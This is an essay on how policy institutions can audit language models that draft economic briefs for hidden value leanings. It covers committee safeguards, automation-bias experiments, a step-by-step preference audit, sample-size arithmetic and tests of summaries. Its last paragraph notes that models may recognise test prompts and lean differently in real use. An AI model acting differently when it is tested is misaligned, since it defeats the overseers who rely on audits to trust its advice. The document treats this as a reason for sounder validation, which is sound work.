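Central banks had ways to limit one person's influence long before they used AI. The most important is deciding by committee. Nine members vote at the Bank of England and twelve at the Federal Reserve, and they bring different priorities and argue about them. If a brief recommends holding rates because "households are under strain", an inflation hawk will object. Deliberation is therefore quite good at catching a leaning in a brief's wording or recommendation.

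A committee is bad at catching a leaning in a brief's choice of evidence. Suppose each brief has a 30% chance of leaving out an important study on how inflation becomes entrenched. If three members read briefs that different people prepared independently, the chance that all three miss the study is under 3%. If they all read the same brief, the chance is 30%, regardless of how many members there are or how well they argue. A member who already knows the study can still bring it up, so long experience helps protect against such omissions. Separate briefs help less if the people who wrote them all used the same chatbot, because they are then likely to leave out the same studies.

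Independent forecasts are another safeguard. Participants in the Federal Reserve's meetings submit their own projections, and the Reserve Banks have their own research staff. Comparing the projections could reveal that a model's inflation forecast is skewed to support a preferred policy, but it would not reveal a difference in λ, which leaves the forecasts unchanged.

The Federal Reserve's staff have sometimes made λ explicit. Past editions of the Tealbook, the briefing they prepare for each rate decision, set out alternative policies side by side. In some editions, the staff also calculated the best path for interest rates under a stated loss function, with equal weights on the inflation gap, the unemployment gap and changes in the interest rate. A committee member could see those weights and disagree with them. If a language model wrote the summary of such a calculation, the weights behind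 its choice of words would not be stated anywhere.

Publishing meeting records mostly helps later. The Federal Reserve releases minutes three weeks after a meeting, and transcripts and staff briefings after about five years. The minutes record members' arguments, so they could reveal a drift towards one side over many meetings, but they would not show which studies a chatbot left out before the meeting began. Historians could look for those omissions once the briefings are released. By then the model version will probably have been withdrawn, and they could not rerun the search unless the central bank had kept the prompts and the retrieved documents. They would also need to know which passages a model drafted, which is a good reason to follow the BIS advice on labelling.

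Outside reviewers can examine the process. After the Bank of England failed to foresee the inflation surge, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, to review its forecasting, and he reported in 2024. In a similar review, economists could prepare a brief without a language model and compare its evidence with that in the version prepared with one. This would catch an omission that every committee member had missed. But a model's leaning in values may never produce a large forecast error like the one that prompted Bernanke's review. In the United States, the law bars Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, from auditing the Federal Reserve's deliberations on monetary policy.

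### How far people defer to a model

All of these arrangements depend on people reading a model's draft critically, and evidence from other professions suggests that they often do not read it critically enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT that the doctors were free to ignore. Although all the doctors had taken a course on using AI, those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound advice.

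An earlier experiment used a task closer to a policy brief. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked management consultants which of a company's brands it should invest in. Anyone relying on the figures alone would choose the wrong brand, but interviews with managers contained the information needed to correct the mistake. About 84% of consultants working without AI chose correctly, compared with 60–70% of those who used GPT-4.

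*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), by Fisher and colleagues, studied a choice that depends on values, whereas both earlier experiments had a right answer. Americans played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and discussed the choice with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot had a partisan slant moved their budgets in its direction, even when they supported the opposite party. The effect on a central banker who reads a mildly tilted brief is probably smaller, because the participants were members of the public and the researchers deliberately made the slant strong.

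Officials may not trust a machine more than they trust a colleague. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran survey experiments in the Netherlands, including one with civil servants, and found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. But rate-setters rely heavily on their human staff, and for good reason. If they trust a model-written brief as much, its leaning will have as much influence as a trusted adviser's would.

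No comparable experiment seems to have tested central bankers. Their task may be harder than that of the doctors or consultants, who could have found the mistake by studying the case in front of them. A rate-setter can notice that an accurate brief leaves out three relevant studies only if they already know those studies.

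## How could an institution validate a model for normative leanings?

If readers often miss a leaning, an institution has to look for it before a model's drafts reach them. Cook and colleagues sketched one way to do this, which they call a preference audit, in a footnote to their conclusion. An institution would give a model familiar economic tasks, such as dividing money or searching for a job, estimate the goals its choices imply, and track those goals over time.

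The footnote gives no sample sizes or thresholds. Its tasks are also a problem, because the standard games are in models' training data through the academic literature, and a model's behaviour in one game is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. A ministry would learn more by using short policy briefs, like the ones its economists write, as the test tasks.

Published work supplies many of the other parts. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) sorts a bank's tests into checks of conceptual soundness, which include reviewing prompts and testing fairness, and outcome analysis, which includes looking for false statements. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, announced a framework in August that organisations can adapt to test many kinds of AI system. An institution could fit a preference audit into either. The steps would be:

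| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the use and the model's role | Published practice |
| 2. Write down the institution's value parameters | Published practice for assumptions that analysts know about |
| 3. Build test briefs whose correct ranking follows from those parameters | Inference |
| 4. Swap winners and losers while keeping the numbers | Published for political topics, inference for economic weights |
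| 5. Vary the wording, the order of the options and the asker's apparent opinion | Published practice |
| 6. Repeat the runs | Published practice |
| 7. Estimate the implied parameter and its uncertainty | Published for risk aversion, inference for ε |
| 8. Compare the estimate with a tolerance set in advance | Inference |
| 9. Retest after every change to the model or prompt | Published practice |

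"Inference" means that the step extends published methods in a way that no institution appears to have tried on policy briefs.

### Stating the use and the values

An institution needs to define a use narrow enough to test, such as "comparing two costed policies in a one-page draft for an economist" rather than "supporting policy work." The model is an adviser in that use, which matters because several models were far less generous as advisers than as players in the dictator game.

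Validators should test the whole set-up that staff use. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment context shifts its preferences far more than paraphrasing, temperature or the order of options does. The test briefs should therefore go through the same interface, system prompt and document search as an economist's real requests.

The institution then records the values its analysis should use and who approved them. A British entry might give ε as 1.3 and the discount rate as 3%, with the Green Book as the source. The entry should also state the income measure, because a household's distance from the median depends on whether analysts measure income before or after housing costs. The Government Analysis Function's manual tells analysts to document whether an analysis has a limited lifespan. The institution should do the same for value parameters, because the American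 guidance that suggested an ε of 1.4 lasted only about 15 months.

Some values, such as the Federal Reserve's λ, have no official number. For these, the institution can require drafts to report the switching point and make no recommendation, and the validator can count any recommendation as a failure.

The institution should run each brief through the model twice, once with the approved values in the prompt and once without them. The first run tests whether the model follows those values, and the second shows what happens when an economist forgets to include them.

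### Test briefs with a known answer

Suppose each brief describes a policy that costs households at twice the median income 100 million euros and benefits households at half the median. The validator varies the benefit, B, and asks whether the ministry should adopt the policy. With distributional weights, gain and cost are equal when

B × 2^ε = 100 × 0.5^ε, so ε = ln(100/B) / ln(4)

If a model switches to approval at a benefit of 40, its implied ε is ln(2.5)/ln(4) ≈ 0.66. The switch should come at 100 for an institution that uses no weights and at 16.5 for one that follows the Green Book.

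| Benefit to poorer households (million euros) | No weights | Model that switches at 40 | Green Book (ε = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 80 | Reject | Approve | Approve |
| 60 | Reject | Approve | Approve |
| 30 | Reject | Reject | Approve |
| 20 | Reject | Reject | Approve |
| 10 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

A ministry that doesn't use distributional weights would find this model too willing to help poorer households at richer ones' expense, while HM Treasury would find it not willing enough.

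The benefits should range well above and below the institution's own switching point, because validators can't assume they know which way a model leans. Most of the experiments on economic choices found that models favour equality, but *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark in which models allocate resources, reports a strong utilitarian tendency that often led to severe inequality.

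Some briefs should be controls that require no value judgement. In one, a policy benefits both groups at no cost, so a model should approve it at any ε. Another gives the model a value of ε and asks it only to calculate the weighted totals. If a model fails these controls, the validator can't tell whether its answers to the other briefs reflect its values or its mistakes.

The briefs should cover buses, childcare, heating and other subjects, with invented figures on different scales, so the result doesn't depend on what commentators usually write about one policy. Each brief should test a single parameter. If the benefit arrived only after 30 years, for example, a rejection could come from either ε or the discount rate.

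A model can have a clear switching point without behaving as if it had an ε. The validator can test for this by moving the two groups further apart, to a third of the median income and three times the median. A euro for the poorer group then counts 9^ε times as much as one for the richer group, instead of 4^ε times. A model with a stable ε of 0.66 should switch at a benefit of about 23. If it still switches at 40, it is probably following a rule of thumb, such as approving any policy that delivers at least 40% of its cost. In that case, an ε of 0.66 would not predict its advice about other income groups.

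In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check with prices. They described a person's tastes to six models and asked how much that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another. The two kinds of answer should agree, but they differed widely, and the differences were persistent, so averaging over more runs would not remove them. A validator can use the same method by asking a model for the smallest benefit that would justify a policy, then comparing the answer with the benefit at which the model switches to approving the policy, as inferred from its approvals.

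### Swapping winners and losers

In the swapped brief, poorer households pay the 100 million and richer households receive the benefit. The swap helps separate a dislike of inequality from loss aversion, which Chupilkin also found in models' policy scores.

Suppose a model counts every loss L times as heavily as a gain of the same size. It will approve the original policy if the benefit exceeds 100L/4^ε, and the swapped policy if the benefit exceeds 100L × 4^ε. The two switching points determine L and ε. If they are 40 and 360, then L = √(40 × 360)/100 = 1.2. Dividing 360 by 40 gives 4^(2ε) = 9, so ε is about 0.79. The original brief alone gave 0.66, which understated the model's inequality aversion because it left out the extra weight on losses.

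Another swap changes the people involved but keeps the incomes and amounts the same. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on political topics, written from opposing sides, and compared the depth and quality of the two answers. Scores for even-handedness ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A ministry could likewise attribute the same costing to a left-wing minister in one brief and a right-wing minister in another, and treat any systematic difference in the model's answers as a fault.

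### Wording, order and opinion

Three wordings, two orders and three versions of the asker's opinion (for, against or none) make 18 prompts for every brief. The validator can assign these versions to briefs at random and estimate the effect of each change with a regression, instead of running all 18 on every brief.

*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) shows that a model's accuracy can depend strongly on a prompt's wording, even when the prompt contains the rule for the right answer. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at a Spanish bank and an insurer, gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a borrower whose debt payments took up 40% of income. The prompt's rules classified 30% to 50% as medium risk. They ran five wordings 100 times each at several temperatures. Asking the model to review the ratio did not solve the problem.

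Some of the model's answers began with "High risk" and then changed to "Medium risk", so whether they counted as errors depended on which line the researchers recorded. A policy draft can also open with one recommendation and close with another, so validators should decide before the test which passage counts. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for larger tests. The researchers converted free-form answers to more than 2,000 questions into comparable choices and measured which brands and countries the models favoured.

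Repeated runs can also show how well an instruction works. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked for the best music album ever, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time at their lowest temperature. The figure fell to zero when the prompt said the user disliked the album, but only to 74% when the prompt called it overrated. A ministry could compare "use ε = 1.3" with "consider distributional effects" in the same way and keep whichever instruction brings the model's approvals closer to the ministry's standard.

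### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a validator wants to know whether an economist who supports a policy gets approval more often than one who expresses no opinion. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses a standard approximation for such questions. The number of runs needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size if it exists. For approval rates of 50% and 60%, n = 7.85 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385. Smaller differences need many more runs:

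| Approval rates to tell apart | Independent runs in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 |

For runs to be independent, they must in effect use different briefs. A validator who ran a single brief 385 times would learn very precisely how the model answers that brief, but nothing about how it answers others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times as large as the one calculated by treating all the questions as independent.

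*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites survey statisticians' correction, which multiplies the required number of runs by the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1). Here m is the number of runs per brief, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the answers to the same brief are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten runs per brief and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the validator would need about 2,120 runs on 212 briefs to match 385 independent ones. Ten runs on each of only 39 briefs would be equivalent to about 71 independent runs. *GYROval* also cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for this kind of calculation, which here means 50 briefs.

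Repeats are still useful because a single answer is a noisy measure of how a model treats a brief, but each additional repeat quickly becomes less useful. In Miller's example, where the chance of a given answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, running each question four times halves the variance of the average score, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

To compare two versions of a model, the validator should give both the same briefs, because the versions will tend to approve many of the same policies. If their approval rates have a correlation of 0.5 across briefs, using the same briefs halves the variance from the choice of briefs. (Miller puts the reduction at a third, but his figures give a half.) With the same spread of approval rates, the validator then needs 131 briefs by Miller's formula, each run four times on each version, to detect a difference of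 ten percentage points.

That makes 1,048 drafts. At five minutes each, a person would need 87 hours to read them, so software will have to classify most of the recommendations while people check a sample.

Setting the temperature to zero would make the answers less variable, but Miller advises against it unless the economists will use the model at that setting. Otherwise, the validator would be measuring a different system from the one they use.

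### The implied parameter and the tolerance

To estimate ε, the validator fits an S-shaped curve in which the chance of approval rises with the logarithm of the benefit, then finds the benefit at which that chance reaches 50%. Buchanan and Foster estimated closed models' risk aversion in a similar way and recommend their code as a protocol for testing AI agents.

To measure the uncertainty, the software resamples whole briefs at random, keeping all the runs of each brief together, and recalculates the estimate many times. *evalci* includes a function for this. If the switching point is 40 with a 95% interval from 33 to 48, the implied ε is 0.66 with an interval from 0.53 to 0.80.

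This interval can still be too narrow if every brief uses the same wording. The validator should therefore use several wordings, estimate ε for each, and report the full spread. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how a statistical model can divide the variation in test results among its sources. If the wording explains more of the variation in a model's approvals than the size of the benefit does, an average ε would be misleading, and the validator should tell managers that the model has no stable ε for this use.

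The institution also has to decide how far a model's ε can differ from its own, and past decisions are a sensible guide. A ministry could calculate the switching point for each of last year's 60 appraisals and count how many lie between its own ε of 1.3 and the model's 0.66. If three do, the model's leaning would have reversed three recommendations. Managers can judge whether that is acceptable far more easily than whether a gap of 0.64 in ε is.

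Suppose the ministry decides to accept any ε from 1.0 to 1.5, which corresponds to switching points from 25 down to 12.5. To pass, a model's whole interval should lie within that range. The model in the example fails, since even 0.80 is too low. A model with an estimate of 1.2 and an interval from 0.8 to 1.6 has neither passed nor failed, so the validator needs more briefs. The validator should not pass a model just because its estimate does not differ significantly from 1.3, since a test with very few briefs would then pass almost any model.

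Whoever approved ε should also approve the tolerance before seeing any results. The institution needs separate tolerances for the effects of order and of the asker's opinion, where the target is no difference. A strict limit there requires many runs, since detecting a five-point difference takes about four times as many as detecting a ten-point one.

### Testing again after a change

An audit result no longer applies once the vendor changes the model or somebody edits the system prompt, adds documents to the search collection or lets the model remember earlier conversations. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest storing the original distribution of answers and measuring how far each later distribution has moved from it. For a recommendation to approve or reject, one of their distance measures is the difference between the original and later approval rates.

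A short weekly test can catch unannounced changes to the model. But on the same assumptions as before, a test of 50 briefs run four times each would reliably detect only shifts of about 16 percentage points or more. The institution would still need to repeat the full audit after any known change, and perhaps twice a year even if there were none. It should also hold some briefs in reserve, since a vendor might train later models on its customers' prompts unless the contract forbids it.

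### Testing summaries

Summarising is a common use of language models, and it needs its own tests because approval rates don't show what a summary leaves out. To find omitted evidence, validators need documents whose contents they already know. Suppose a team writes 100 mock evaluations of energy payments, each with four findings in favour of the payment and four against. Two economists independently check that the findings on each side are equally strong. The model's summaries keep 65% of the findings in favour and 48% of those against.

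That gap could come from a leaning or from the way the team wrote the documents. To find out which, the team rewrites each evaluation so that the numbers that supported the payment now count against it. If the model still keeps more of the findings in favour, it has a leaning. If it keeps the same numbers as before, even though they now support the other side, something else about those findings caused the gap. The method also works for search, with a collection of 60 studies in place of the eight findings.

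An institution also needs to count separately how often a model's summaries omit caveats. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in model summaries as in human ones. If 10% of human summaries overgeneralised, about 35% of model summaries would.

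It is a sign of a normative leaning if a model drops the caveat "in one region only" from a finding that favours the payment but keeps it in a finding against the payment. If the model drops caveats equally from both sides, the problem is accuracy. The validator should therefore compare the share of caveats the model keeps on each side.

Counting can't measure tone, so people should also read the summaries without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. They could be asked which policy the author seems to prefer, with no option to answer "neither". If the summaries don't lean, the answers should split about evenly. Detecting a 60–40 split would take about 194 summaries, each on a different document and read by one person. The readers should hold a range of political views, because someone who already favours the payment may see praise for it as neutral.

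Even in a blind trial, readers may guess whether a model or a person wrote the text. Australia's securities regulator commissioned a blind trial in 2024 in which summaries by Llama 2 scored 47% and human ones 81%, according to the technology site Futurism. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* reports that three of the five reviewers later said they had guessed they were reading AI text. Llama 2 is long out of date, so its score is weak evidence about current models, but blinding readers is still difficult. Validators should ask each reader to guess the author and check whether the ratings depend on the guess.

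A language model can rate summaries much faster, but its ratings may be unreliable. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites evidence that models inflate the scores of text that resembles their own and tend to favour fluent, generic writing. Close agreement between two model judges is weak evidence that their ratings are right. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with two other models on 92% and 94% of even-handedness ratings, while human raters agreed only 85% of the time. Yet Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one of the answers had failed to engage with the request. A model judge could likewise pass a polite summary that left out one side's evidence. Model judges are better suited to counting findings and caveats, because a person can check the count.

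### Relying less on tests

An institution can also organise its work so that an undetected leaning does less harm. The main options are:

| Safeguard | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the weights in the institution's own software | Analysts must estimate who gains and loses under every option | The model still influences the baseline, the time horizon or the evidence |
| Require a table of results at several parameter values | Longer briefs | Readers follow the text and skip the table |
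| Use several models | A contract and an audit for each | The models share the same leaning |
| Limit the permitted uses | Staff save less time | Staff turn to unapproved chatbots |
| Keep logs | Secure storage and staff time | Nobody examines them |
| Secure contract rights to notice and a fixed version | A higher price and slower access to improvements | The vendor eventually withdraws the version |

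Fixing the weights in software offers the most protection when an analysis ends in a number. A short program can check that every figure in the model's draft matches the software's totals. It can also print the results table, including the switching point and the unweighted total, so that the model cannot influence which parameter values appear. These measures don't help with a literature review, because it has no total to calculate.

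An institution that compares several models learns more from their disagreements than from their agreement. Models tend to agree with one another, so three matching recommendations are weak evidence that any of them is right. If one model recommends the tax cut and another the targeted payment, the choice may be close to a switching point, and an economist should look at it before the draft goes further.

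Limits on use can easily miss the stage where a model's leanings are harder to notice. A rule that bans models from ranking policies but lets them search for evidence still allows those leanings to affect which studies are found. It would be safer to let staff use a model to summarise a single named report, since a colleague can check the summary against the original, and to require a person to search as well whenever a brief depends on a choice of studies.

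A useful log has to contain the full prompt, any hidden instructions the institution controls, the retrieved documents, the model version, the settings and the model's draft. If it also includes the final text, reviewers can see what economists routinely correct. At a central bank, the log would hold market-sensitive drafts from the days before a rate decision. Access should be restricted because a leak could do more damage than the leaning the log was meant to reveal.

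Version pinning is the right to keep using a named version for an agreed period. The contract should allow enough overlap between the old and new versions to run the full audit on both. Pinning should cover the vendor's hidden instructions and filters as well as the model. Running an open-weight model on the institution's own servers gives the most control, but the institution has to maintain the hardware and may have to accept a weaker model.

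Models can often tell test prompts from real ones, so a model could pass the audit and still lean in daily use. Validators should therefore make some tests out of logged requests. They can take a genuine brief, change one figure so that the correct recommendation reverses, and send it through an economist's ordinary account. They can also compare approval rates in the audit with those in real drafts on policies with similar switching points. A gap wouldn't prove that the model had recognised the test, because real requests contain economists' own opinions and messier evidence. But managers should not rely on the audit until somebody has explained the gap. In the meantime, the institution can still use weights fixed in its own software, which do not depend on how the model behaves.
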